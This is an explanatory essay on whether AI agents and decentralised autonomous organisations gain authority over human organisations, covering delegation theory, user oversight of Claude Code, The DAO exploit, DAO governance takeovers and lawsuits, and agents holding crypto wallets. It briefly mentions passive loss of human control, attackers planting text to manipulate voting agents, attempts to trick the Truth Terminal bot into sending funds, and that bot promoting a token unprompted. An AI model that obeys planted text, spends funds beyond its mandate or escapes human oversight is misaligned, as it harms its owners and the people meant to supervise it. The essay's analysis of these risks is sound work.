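# Whether and When AI Systems and Decentralised Platforms Will Gain Authority over Human Organisations

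## What authority over an organisation means and how forecasts of it are judged

Authority over an organisation is the power to make decisions that bind it, such as whom it hires and dismisses, which contracts it signs and how it spends its money. In a company, the shareholders and the board delegate parts of this power to managers, who delegate some of it to their staff. Software has helped people make such decisions for decades. Since about 2013, forecasters have said that software will start to make them itself, either because AI systems become good enough that people hand decisions over, or because organisations move their money and rules onto shared computer networks that nobody owns. Some of these forecasts included dates, among them several that the research firm Gartner and the World Economic Forum published in 2015, so they can be proved wrong. Whether they were wrong depends a good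 deal on how one defines "authority".

### Formal and effective authority

A credit officer at a bank has two hundred loan applications to clear by evening, so she signs whatever a scoring program recommends. Formal authority is the right to decide under law, contract or an organisation's own rules, and the bank's rules give her that right. Effective authority is the power to decide in practice, whoever holds the formal right, and she has very little of it. If someone reset the program to refuse every applicant under thirty, the bank would start refusing them the next morning, with her signature on each refusal.

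The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a similar arrangement in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned a woman down after a bad report from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, the agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. Formally they did, but a German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers "in almost all cases". Given that finding, the CJEU held that where a score plays a determining role, producing it already counts as an automated decision about the person. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the person might get no explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not computed and the agency, as a mere supplier,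 would not have to. The ruling concerns only data protection, but in that field the court went by effective authority rather than by who formally signed off on the decision.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic explanation of why a competent superior would approve a proposal without checking it ("real" here means effective). She can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because an uninformed choice could turn out worse. Let *E* be the probability that she informs herself about the options and *e* the probability that he does. She makes her own choice with probability *E*. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* only he is informed, and she approves his proposal. If an officer can study one file in ten (*E* = 0.1) and a program produces a usable rating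 for nine in ten (*e* = 0.9), the program decides 81% of cases and the officer 10%, while in the other 9% neither has enough information to act.

The model also explains how effective authority can shift while the rules stay the same. The superior earns a profit of *B* from her own preferred option and can expect a fraction α of *B* from the option the subordinate prefers. Her expected profit, before subtracting her effort, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, so each extra unit of *E* adds *B*(1 − *e*α). With α at 0.8, a rise in *e* from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that gain from 0.6*B* to 0.24*B*. Better advice makes checking less worthwhile, so a sensible superior checks less and gives up control without being negligent. Aghion and Tirole add other pressures in the same direction, such as overload, urgent decisions, and several superiors who must all agree before they can intervene.

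The analogy is imperfect because a human subordinate has career interests and a scoring program has none, but the people who built the program did make choices. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes companies that buy AI advice as delegating twice, once to the system and once to the vendor that trained it. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after the training that instils values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. A customer can rewrite its instructions to such a model but cannot undo the training, so the vendor keeps part of the effective authority.

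A human signature can still be meaningful. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it upwards. This test was meant for laboratories but applies equally well to a credit desk. The officer with two hundred files fails it because she cannot inspect the evidence and objections for each one. Even with more time, she might still fail because of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny.

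### Decisions handed over and taken back

The bank can switch its scoring program off, so the arrangement is a revocable delegation, a handover of decisions that whoever made it can still take back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assert that formal decision rights inside an organisation never leave the top, since the boss can always overturn a subordinate. The subordinate has only an informal understanding, which lasts as long as both sides find it worth keeping. Aghion and Tirole, however, allow that a contract, a corporate charter or a law can give someone an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. Shareholders, for instance, elect directors and vote on mergers but have no formal say in most of what the directors then do.

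Forecasts about AI are harder to judge when an organisation could take back the authority it has delegated but never does. Two banks might use the same program to score loan applications, with the same rule that any officer may overrule it. At the first, officers overrule it a few times a week, and management once stopped using it for a month after a run of bad loans. At the second, nobody has overruled it in ten years, the staff who knew how to judge an application have left, and rival lenders answer customers in seconds. Both banks have the same formal powers, but only the first has shown that it can use them. The second bank's record would look the same whether the program gave no cause to intervene or nobody was still able to, and an outsider cannot tell which is true until the program goes badly wrong.

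The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "passive" loss of control for cases where people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how this could happen without anyone intending harm, but makes no claim about how likely it is. In the illustration, institutions rely more on AI because a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours it, the work becomes too hard for people alone to supervise, and the institutions turn to AI auditors.

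Some evidence on how people supervise AI day to day comes from the AI developer Anthropic, though it concerns software work rather than boardrooms, and Anthropic sells the product studied. That product, Claude Code, is a programming tool that edits files and runs commands. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let it work without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Half a year later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans they saw. Anthropic took the 97%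 as a sign that many people approve by reflex, although it does not prove inattention, since most single actions are probably harmless. The company made an automated check the default in place of step-by-step approval, and users can switch back. On these figures, people exercised far more authority over plans than over single actions, even though approving every action looks like stricter control.

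Taking back delegated authority does not undo what was done with it. A bank that switches off its lending program still has the loans the program made. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. It calls for stricter safeguards on tasks with irreversible effects, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or emailing an outsider, than on writing a draft that can be thrown away.

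### AI agents and blockchains

The forecasts concern two technologies. The first is the AI agent, a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as ordering, paying or messaging, without a person approving each step. Anthropic notes that the term has no agreed definition. Its study counted any AI system with tools that let it act, while the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires planning and "little to no human oversight". Being an agent is different from having authority. The credit-scoring program is not an agent, because it only produces a number, but it determines who gets a loan. An agent that only reorders printer paper has no authority over anything important.

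The other technology is the blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and no single party can alter. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that moves money or rights automatically when its conditions are met. A token is a tradable unit that the blockchain records. People can use these to build a decentralised platform, an online service that runs on rules in shared software that no single owner can change, such as an exchange where strangers trade tokens directly. They can also build a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which keeps its funds and rules in smart contracts and usually decides by votes of token holders.

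Suppose a club wants to fund local projects. Ordinarily it would elect a treasurer, who could empty the account. As a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), it would instead put the money in a smart contract, a program that pays out once holders of more than half the tokens vote for a proposal. No treasurer could take the money, but nobody could quickly fix a mistake in the program, and a member who bought most of the tokens would control the funds. "Autonomous" means that the rules execute themselves; people still make the decisions unless they hand their votes to software.

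An AI agent can weigh up a situation its designers never foresaw, but it normally runs on a company's computers and pays from a company's account, so someone can shut it down. A smart contract on a blockchain is hard to stop because no single party can change its rules, but it has no judgement. Many of the bolder forecasts depend on combining the two, because an agent in sole control of funds on a blockchain would have delegated authority without the usual person at the top who can overturn it.

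### Four questions for any case

Announcements that an AI "runs" a business or "joins" a board rarely make clear how much authority has changed hands. Four questions help to find out:

1. What does the system decide?
2. Who is bound by its decisions?
3. Who can overrule it, and has anyone done so?
4. Who holds the money, and who answers in law?

The first question separates a system that decides from one that only proposes, though a proposal nobody examines is in effect a decision, as in the credit desk example. Park adds that a system which chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the final sign-off. The second question matters because the people a system binds are often not those who chose to use it. In algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers, the workers are bound by a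 system that the firm chose.

The second half of the third question matters more than the first. A right to overrule is easy to write into a contract or a press release, so a dated case in which someone used it and the system's decision was overturned is much better evidence that the right is real.

The fourth depends on legal personhood, the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Companies have this capacity. A system without it cannot own money or owe damages, so a person or company behind it must do so, and that party has a strong motive to keep the power to switch the system off. Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they put in but do not owe its debts, weakens that motive somewhat. If an AI system ran a company with little money, people the company harmed might win in court and still collect almost nothing.

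### How to check a dated forecast

To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a test, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% probability that the official company register of at least one country will list an AI system as a director by 31 December 2030. Anyone could check the registers on that date to see whether one does.

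The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the register lists such a director, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; if it lists none, the forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *q* and announces *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A single score proves little, since events with a 20% probability happen one time in five, and only an average over many forecasts shows skill.

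A forecast could instead leave out the register and say loosely that "by 2030 an AI will sit on a company board". A firm then announces that its program has a seat. The directors hear the program's recommendation before each vote, but the register lists only human beings. The forecaster cites the announcement and claims a score of 0.04. A critic replies that the program has no vote and that the firm could drop it at any time, and assigns 0.64. They agree on every fact about the firm, but their scores differ sixteenfold because nobody settled beforehand what "sit on a board" meant, so each side can pick the reading that suits it.

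Forecasts about formal authority are the easy ones to settle, because registers, contracts and statutes record it. But a criterion tight enough to be settled this way can miss who actually runs an organisation. An AI director that takes instructions from the founder would satisfy the register test without changing who runs the firm, while no register would show the influence of the program that the bank has not overruled in ten years. Effective authority has to be measured indirectly, for example by the share of recommendations that people overturn. A low share can mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is inattentive, as with Claude Code's 97%. The share of bad recommendations that people overturn would be a better measure, if someone independent could establish which ones were bad.

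Forecasts are also hard to score fairly when they come true late or give no probability. If a forecaster predicted an event for 2020 and it happens in 2026, the forecast counts as a miss, even if the forecaster was right about the direction of change and the sceptics were wrong. If a forecaster wrote only that something "will" happen, treating this as 100% gives a miss the worst possible score, 1, which may be harsher than the forecaster deserves. It is often fairest to record only a hit or miss and how late the event came.

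Some forecasts concern organisations that run on blockchains, or software that holds money, takes a board seat or manages workers. Others concern shops and whole companies managed by AI agents. The broadest forecasts are that institutions across society will gradually give up control, or that AI systems will take it within a few years.

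## Decentralised autonomous organisations since The DAO of 2016

In September 2013, three writers published essays within a fortnight of one another about companies that would run as software. The first was Daniel Larimer, a programmer. Wright (2021), in *The rise of decentralized autonomous organizations*, credits him with the idea of an organisation whose source code defines its bylaws. The others were Larimer's father, Stan, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of *Bitcoin Magazine*. All three started from Bitcoin, the digital currency that introduced the blockchain. Seen as a company, Bitcoin has no managers, only shareholders, who own the coins, and a workforce of "miners", whose computers check transactions in return for new coins.

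### What the code was supposed to replace

In *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics*, the elder Larimer (2013) described corporations that would not depend on human honesty. They would run "without any human involvement", under published rules that no executive could bend. He thought the people who create such a company were its weak point, because governments can put pressure on them, so they should cut their ties with it early. He added that nobody would be able to regulate the resulting company. His list of companies that might appear within a year or a decade included a crowd-sourced venture capital firm, and The DAO launched as one less than three years later.

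Automation had so far replaced manual workers and left management alone. In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, Buterin (2013) asked whether software could replace the managers instead, while people kept the specialised tasks. The code would contain the company's mission, bring in revenue, pay people and find hardware to run on. Whoever owned the computer could switch the program off or rewrite it to send themselves all the money, so Buterin proposed to spread the program over up to a thousand computers. The secret key to the company's funds would be split among them so that any 501 of them, but no fewer, could sign a payment together. This was slow, since the work grows with roughly the cube of the number of computers, so he would have left the more complex thinking to outside contractors.

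Buterin (2014), in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, summed up a DAO as "automation at the center, humans at the edges", the reverse of a factory full of robots, where people are in charge and machines do the work. He also separated the DAO from a plain decentralised organisation, in which members make the decisions and the code only carries them out. His test was whether a majority of members banding together to direct the funds is a fault, as in a DAO, or the way the organisation is supposed to work.

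By that test most of the organisations now called DAOs are misnamed, because their token holders vote on what to do. They have tested whether a large group of strangers can run an organisation without managers, not whether software can run one. Even Bitcoin was less leaderless than it looked. *Decentralized Autonomous Jedi Mind Tricks*, an essay by the younger Larimer and Charles Evans, observes that if Bitcoin is a company, its coin holders own non-voting shares and its miners have all the votes.

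### The DAO and the fork

The first DAO to attract wide attention was an investment fund called The DAO. It ran on Ethereum, a blockchain co-founded by Buterin that can execute smart contracts. The fund grew out of a software framework that Slock.it, a small blockchain company, began developing in June 2015 with help from volunteers (DuPont 2017, *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*). Christoph Jentzsch wrote most of the code.

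The token sale opened on 30 April 2016 and lasted 28 days. Anyone could send ether, Ethereum's currency, to the smart contract and receive DAO tokens. By 21 May more than 11,000 investors had put in ether worth over $150 million. The sale eventually raised about 11.5 million ether, and by some counts there were more than 18,000 token holders. Dollar figures vary with the price of ether on the day, and *If Rockefeller Were a Coder* (Reyes, 2019) gives $168 million. Ownership was fairly spread out, with the largest investor holding under 4% of the tokens in mid-May and the top hundred about 46%.

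A contractor who wanted money would submit a proposal with payment terms. Volunteer "curators" would check who the contractor was and whether the project was legal, and then put it on an approved list. They could keep a project off the list but could not spend the fund's money. Token holders would then vote, and those with more tokens had more weight. The code required votes from holders of at least a fifth of all tokens, or more if the sum was large. If the proposal passed, the contract would release the ether, and any profits would go back to the token holders. A member who disliked the fund's direction could "split" by moving his share into a new "child" fund with the same rules, where it had to stay for 28 days.

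The flaw was in the split function, which moved a member's ether to the child fund and paid out any reward due before setting the member's recorded balance to zero. On Ethereum, a member can be a smart contract, which runs its own code whenever a payment arrives. When the reward arrived, the attacker's contract requested the split again. The recorded balance had not yet changed, so the function moved the full amount a second time. An attacker with a balance of 100 ether could extract 3,000 ether in thirty rounds.

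Programmers knew about this kind of flaw before the attack. One blogged about it on 9 June, and by 14 June fixes had been proposed, but they had to wait for the members' approval. On 17 June the attacker moved 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the fund and worth around $50 million, into a child fund. Nobody at The DAO had the authority to freeze withdrawals, which an ordinary investment firm would have done as soon as it heard of the problem.

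Because of the 28-day hold, the attacker could not yet spend the ether. Some people argued that the attacker had broken no rule, since the code was the rules and had allowed the withdrawal. Others wanted the ether back. Ethereum's developers released a new version of the network's software with a one-off instruction to move The DAO's ether to a recovery contract, from which token holders could withdraw it. Most of the network switched to the new version on 20 July 2016. A change like this, which older versions of the software reject, is called a hard fork. It reversed the attack's effect on balances but left the record of the attack on the blockchain. A minority refused to install the new version and carried on with the unaltered ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins.

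So the developers who wrote the new version and the operators who chose to run it could overrule the code, although they had no formal authority over The DAO. Two years earlier, Buterin had described a precedent from 2013, when a software mismatch split Bitcoin's ledger in two and the operators of the big mining pools agreed in an online chat which version to abandon. He conceded that Bitcoin had then behaved like an organisation run by its members.

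It is harder to say how far this power extends. The DAO held nearly 14% of all ether then in existence, so a large part of the community had a stake in its rescue, and the holding period gave them a month to organise. When an accident in November 2017 locked up more than 500,000 ether belonging to users of the Parity wallet, Ethereum's users argued for months and did not fork. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) still lists it as unclear how far other forms of governance can overrule a DAO's code. The extent of this power seems to depend on how many people outside the organisation would lose money if they did nothing.

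### Who votes, and how much their votes weigh

Thousands of DAOs followed. The most successful ones govern financial services on blockchains, such as lending or token exchanges, and token holders vote on things like interest rates and which assets borrowers may pledge. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on how this works in practice. One study it cites put average participation at 6.3%, against 70–80% in conventional corporations. Another found that turnout among eligible voters had fallen over time to 1–2%. At Uniswap, an exchange, and Compound, a lending service, voters used on average less than 10% of the tokens. Some of these studies counted people and others counted tokens, but all found low participation.

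Low turnout makes a DAO easier to take over, because anyone can buy the tokens that carry votes. Suppose a DAO has a million tokens and 100,000 of them are used in a vote. A voter with 60,000 of those tokens holds 6% of the total but casts 60% of the votes. More generally, anyone who holds more tokens than the other voters cast in total can outvote them, even if they are unanimous. A quorum of a fifth, like The DAO's, would block this vote because turnout was only 10%, but if turnout were usually that low, it would also block nearly everything else the DAO tried to do.

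Build Finance was a DAO set up around September 2020 to fund new ventures that would adopt its BUILD token. In February 2022 a member who had gathered a large number of tokens proposed to give himself the power to issue new ones. His first proposal failed, but his second passed and left the other members with no say. He created more than a billion new tokens, sold them along with the DAO's holdings, and passed the proceeds, about 160 ether or $470,000, through services that hide where coins come from. Members asked for the money back and did not get it. Every step had followed the DAO's rules, and nobody proposed forking Ethereum to recover this comparatively small sum, as had been done for The DAO in 2016.

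Larger DAOs have had similar trouble. In April 2022 an attacker took over the vote at Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to hold its value at one dollar. Balietti and colleagues put the loss at $182 million. The attacker borrowed the money for the votes and repaid it within a single blockchain transaction. In mid-2024 a trader known as Humpy built up enough Compound tokens to pass a proposal sending part of the organisation's reserves to a vault under his control. He dropped it days later because of a bargain he negotiated with the people on the other side.

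The day-to-day concentration of voting power probably matters more than dramatic cases like these. In an analysis of 342 DAOs that Balietti and colleagues cite, voters who each cast over 5% of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power. The people managing proposals also earned 9.5% above the market by trading the tokens around votes, while other voters earned nothing significant. A study of 872 DAOs, by a group that included Balietti, found that in 7.54% of them, founders, developers and other insiders had on average enough votes to decide the outcome on their own. Insiders can also steer an organisation without an outright majority, for instance by writing the proposals.

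Low turnout is the problem AI seems best suited to fix. Balietti and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could watch for proposals that affect its owner, then alert him or vote on his behalf according to preferences he had set in advance. They also describe Ailve DAO, an experimental project in which an AI agent analyses all proposals, votes on them and pays out funds. This would be much closer to Buterin's definition, which puts automation at the centre. The risks they list include owners who trust the agent too much to update their preferences, and attackers who plant text that manipulates it. Another problem is that if turnout rose from 10% to 90% because most holders used the same voting agent, the company that trained the agent would have more influence over the outcome than any large holder has today.

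### Who answers in law

In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that The DAO's tokens had been securities, which meant that their sale fell under federal law, contrary to Stan Larimer's claim that nobody could regulate these organisations. Reyes reports that many commentators thought The DAO's participants could be liable for its losses as partners in a general partnership. Each partner in a general partnership can owe the whole debt, so a holder who had put in $50 might in theory have had to answer for $55 million, the amount Reyes says was taken.

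Because of the fork, no court had to decide that question in 2016, but one later did. In September 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, which ran a service for trading with borrowed money. A year earlier, the founders had transferred control from their company to token holders, partly hoping to put the business beyond regulators' reach. Ooki DAO had no office where the papers could be delivered, so the agency posted them in the website's help chat and on its discussion forum. A federal judge in California, William Orrick, accepted this and held that token holders who vote can form an unincorporated association, which can be sued. Nobody appeared for the defence, and in June 2023 he ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

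The Lido DAO case involved wealthier investors. Lido pools people's ether and earns a return on it by helping to run the Ethereum network. A man who had lost money on its tokens sued the DAO and several investment firms that held large amounts of them. In November 2024 another federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, let most of the case proceed. He held that, on the facts alleged, Lido was a general partnership, and three of the firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, could be partners in it because they had taken part in running it. He dismissed the claims against a fourth firm because its alleged role was too slight. The ruling decided only that the remaining claims could proceed. Still, it leaves large holders with a difficult choice, because the more they do to govern a DAO, the more likely they are to be liable for its debts.

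Since July 2021 a DAO has been able to register in Wyoming as a limited liability company. The original statute allowed the DAO to describe itself as "algorithmically managed", provided that someone could update its smart contracts. This condition was close to the opposite of what the Larimers had in mind. A second Wyoming law, in force since July 2024, created a form for non-profit DAOs with at least a hundred members. When Hassan and De Filippi wrote in 2021, the common view was that an autonomous DAO could not be a legal person, because a legal person needs identifiable people who are responsible for it. The Wyoming laws are consistent with this view, since they granted personhood to DAOs that accepted that requirement.

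Several large DAOs moved towards ordinary corporate arrangements or suspended voting in 2025. Uniswap's token holders voted in September to adopt Wyoming's non-profit form, and in December to transfer most of its foundation's work to Uniswap Labs, the company that had built the exchange. Holders of ApeCoin, a token linked to the Bored Ape collection of digital art, voted in June to close their DAO and pass its functions to a new company. Yuga Labs, the firm behind the collection, had proposed this, and its chief executive complained that the DAO was slow and unserious. Also in June, Jupiter, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, suspended its DAO's votes until the end of the year, saying that trust had broken down.

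### The forecasts of 2015

In the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), a survey of some 800 technology executives and experts, 58% of respondents expected 10% of global gross domestic product to be "stored on blockchain technology" by 2025. The average expected date was 2027.

The wording is odd, since gross domestic product is what the world produces in a year and cannot be stored. The survey used the market value of bitcoin as its measure, which it put at about $20 billion, or 0.025% of world output. By that measure the 58% were wrong. At their peak in October 2025, all cryptocurrencies together were worth a little over $4 trillion, less than 4% of world output. To reach 10% by the end of 2027, they would need to be worth about $12 trillion. Growth since 2015 has still been enormous, and one could still defend the forecast by counting payments instead. Transfers of tokens pegged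 to the dollar already total tens of trillions of dollars a year, although much of that is automated trading that passes the same money back and forth.

The second forecast was that a government would collect tax through a blockchain for the first time, which respondents on average expected in 2023 and 73% expected by 2025. It came true early if paying tax in cryptocurrency counts. From November 2018 Ohio let businesses pay state taxes in bitcoin, though a payment company converted the bitcoin to dollars before the state received the money. Few businesses used the scheme, and a new state treasurer suspended it in October 2019 over doubts about whether the scheme and its payment company had been lawfully approved. The Swiss canton of Zug has accepted bitcoin and ether for taxes since 2021, also through an intermediary. The World Economic Forum had also raised the possibility of a small transaction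 tax built into the blockchain itself, but in both Ohio and Zug the tax office still decided what people owed, and the blockchain was used only for payment.

### Services that run without managers

Defenders of DAOs can fairly reply that this history dwells on failures. The lending system MakerDAO (now called Sky), whose token dates from 2017, and the Uniswap exchange, which dates from 2018, both still operate. Anyone can inspect their transactions and votes, which is more than most companies allow. Balietti and colleagues also point to ConstitutionDAO, whose members raised over $40 million within days in 2021 to bid for an original copy of the US Constitution. When they lost the auction, the smart contract gave refunds without anyone having to approve them.

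Uniswap is probably the best example, because code sets the price, which is its central decision. In its early versions, a pool holds two tokens, and every trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged. Suppose a pool holds 10 ether and 20,000 dollar tokens, so the product is 200,000. If a buyer removes one ether, nine remain, and the pool must end up with 22,222 dollar tokens. The buyer therefore pays 2,222, ignoring fees. Each purchase of ether raises its price. This rule applies to everyone who trades in the pool, and it is harder to overrule than almost any manager's decision, because neither the company that wrote it nor a majority of token holders can set a different price for a particular customer.

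But the rule works without managers because it leaves few decisions to make. People still make the decisions that need judgement. MakerDAO's holders vote on what borrowers may pledge as security and how much the system may lend against it, and Uniswap's holders vote on whether to charge a fee. Ethereum, the blockchain underneath, also depends on a small group. According to a study that Balietti and colleagues cite, ten individuals wrote 68% of the formal proposals to change it. Buterin's company of 2013 was supposed to pay its own workers and find its own hardware, with no direction from above. Uniswap has never done that. A company with ordinary employees wrote its code, and in the same vote in December 2025 Uniswap's holders gave that company an annual budget to keep developing it.

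## Software agents that hold and spend their own money

In October 2015, while Slock.it was still working on the code for The DAO, Gartner (2015) forecast that "autonomous software agents outside of human control" would take part in 5% of all economic transactions by 2020. Programs already traded shares and placed orders, but Gartner called them automated rather than fully autonomous because they were "directly tethered to a robust collection of mechanisms controlled by humans", meaning corporate, legal and financial systems. It expected the new agents to "hold value themselves", and algorithms "set free on the blockchain" to take on banking, insurance and crowdfunding.

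### Two readings of the 5%

Gartner gave no probability or resolution criterion for the forecast, and did not specify whether to count transactions or add up their value. If automated trading counts, the forecast was arguably already true by value when Gartner made it. Currency markets alone turned over about $5 trillion a day at the time, matching a year of world output in fifteen days, and programs placed a large share of the orders.

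A stricter reading counts only agents that own their money and operate outside human control. The closest example in 2020 was probably Uniswap, an exchange that sets prices automatically. It handled under $100 billion that year, less than currency markets traded in an hour, and the tokens in its pools belonged to people who could withdraw them, so the share was close to zero. This reading is also fairer, because Gartner itself distinguished agents tied to human control from autonomous ones. The forecast was wrong, and six years after its deadline it is still far from coming true.

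In January 2016 Gartner (2016) made a tamer forecast for China, that "smart machines" would make 5% of digital commerce purchases in 2020, up from almost none. In the first of three stages, people would tell a device such as a smart speaker to place an order. In the second, the machine would learn their routines and buy things with advance permission. In the third, it would predict what they needed and buy it unasked. The owner could still intervene at that stage, so Gartner was forecasting revocable delegation.

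The 5% figure is conceivable if spoken orders and automatically renewed subscriptions count as purchases by machines, but it cannot be checked because China's retail statistics do not list these separately. A spoken order is still a person's decision, and a renewal involves no learning. Purchases that machines made without being asked were negligible in 2020, when no assistant on sale could make them reliably.

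### How a program comes to control money

Banks must identify their customers, so they open accounts for people and companies but not for programs. Blockchains have no such rule. A blockchain wallet consists of an address, which can receive money from anyone, and a secret key, which signs payments. The computers that keep the ledger check that each signature matches the address, but they cannot determine whether a person or a program produced it. Software that can read the key can therefore spend the money without a bank account or a legal identity.

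Anyone else who can read the key to an agent's wallet can also spend its money. The developer who set up the wallet usually has a copy, and the company that owns the computer may be able to get one. Buterin wanted to solve this problem in 2013 by splitting the key among a thousand computers. The usual arrangement today is much simpler. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how a developer puts money into the agent's wallet, typically in USDC, a token that the company Circle keeps at one dollar. The agent then decides what to buy for its task, such as fresh data or help from a stronger AI model, without anyone approving each purchase. The developer decides whether to top up the balance.

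Many of these payments go through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It uses a status code that web engineers reserved in the 1990s for "Payment Required" but never put to use. When an agent requests data from a server, the server replies with the code and a price. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and sends the request again. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

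Card payments are poorly suited to small sums. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard online card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so a seller would pay 30 cents to collect 10. The blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis found that over 87% of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain launched by Coinbase, were for less than 10 cents.

Agents that book a flight or manage a subscription for someone mostly use cards. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes this kind of commerce from software paying software. When an agent buys for a customer, the account stays in her name, and she authorises the agent to buy, say, a ticket for under $400. Google's AP2 standard lets a merchant verify her authorisation. Preset limits are also spreading to payments between programs. According to Dune, a blockchain data company, a newer protocol from the payment firms Stripe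 and Tempo lets an agent authorise a spending limit and then make many tiny payments within it.

A wallet containing $400 and a card with a $400 limit restrict an agent about equally. They differ more after a mistake, because a cardholder can dispute a charge, while a blockchain payment normally stands unless the seller chooses to refund it. Even with cards, nobody has settled who should bear the loss if an agent buys the wrong thing. Visa says it could be the customer, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model or the merchant, and warns that clear precedents may not exist yet.

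### Truth Terminal and the agents of 2026

The best-known agent with its own money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, released on the social network X in 2024. He had trained a freely downloadable Llama model on his own conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The bot posted crude jokes and preached an invented religion. That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it about $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an unknown person created a token called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) in honour of the religion, and an X user asked the bot for a wallet address so that people could send it some. The Information reported that the bot began promoting the token without prompting from Ayrey. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, puts its holding at about 1.93 million GOAT, which was worth about $1 million when the price reached 52 cents.

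The bot generated publicity by writing posts, though Ayrey filtered out racist ones and chose which messages it answered. It could not move the money, and Lazar calls the many attempts to trick it into sending funds pointless because it could act only through Ayrey. Ayrey also owned 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000, so he stood to gain from whatever the bot wrote about the token. At one point the price plunged after someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. Buyers seem to have been paying partly for the bot's apparent independence. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, reports that Ayrey later sold another joke token from the bot's holdings in a private sale, on condition that the buyer hold the tokens responsibly.

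Many more agents appeared in early 2026. OpenClaw is a free program that people install on their own computers and connect to an AI model, their messages and, if they like, a wallet. Moltbook opened that January as a social network where only agents were supposed to post. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain developer, reports over 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700, or 12%, were active during a three-week study. In February security researchers found the site's database exposed. It listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million registrations made by then, and nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent. Agents probably held some of the conversations without an owner dictating them, but a reader could not tell which. Posting was also free, so Moltbook is better evidence that people will let agents run freely on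 their computers than that agents can manage money.

Automaton, which the programmer Sigil Wen released in February 2026, was a more direct attempt at financial independence. Each copy has a wallet, pays for its own computing and shuts down if its balance reaches zero. This rule does not show that any copy earns enough to cover its costs. Better evidence would be accounts showing that a copy covered its costs for several months with income from people unconnected to its owner, without drawing on its initial funding. Nobody appears to have published such accounts.

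### How much agents spend

By the third quarter of 2026 Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Grigera Naón also reports that about 90% of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, which suggests that developers are using them for ongoing work. But the number of payments is easy to inflate. An operator could put a dollar into each of a thousand wallets, have every wallet buy something from a shop he also owns, and then send the takings back to the wallets. The ledger would show a thousand sales, but he would have spent nothing because the facilitator paid the network's fees.

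*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for such loops by tracing where money came from and went. It covered 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. In another 64%, buyer and seller belonged to the same cluster of linked wallets, for example because the same source had funded both. A company that manages many customers' agents would leave a similar trail, so some of these payments could be innocent, but they are still not evidence of independent trade. Ling and colleagues put the value of independent trade between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million.

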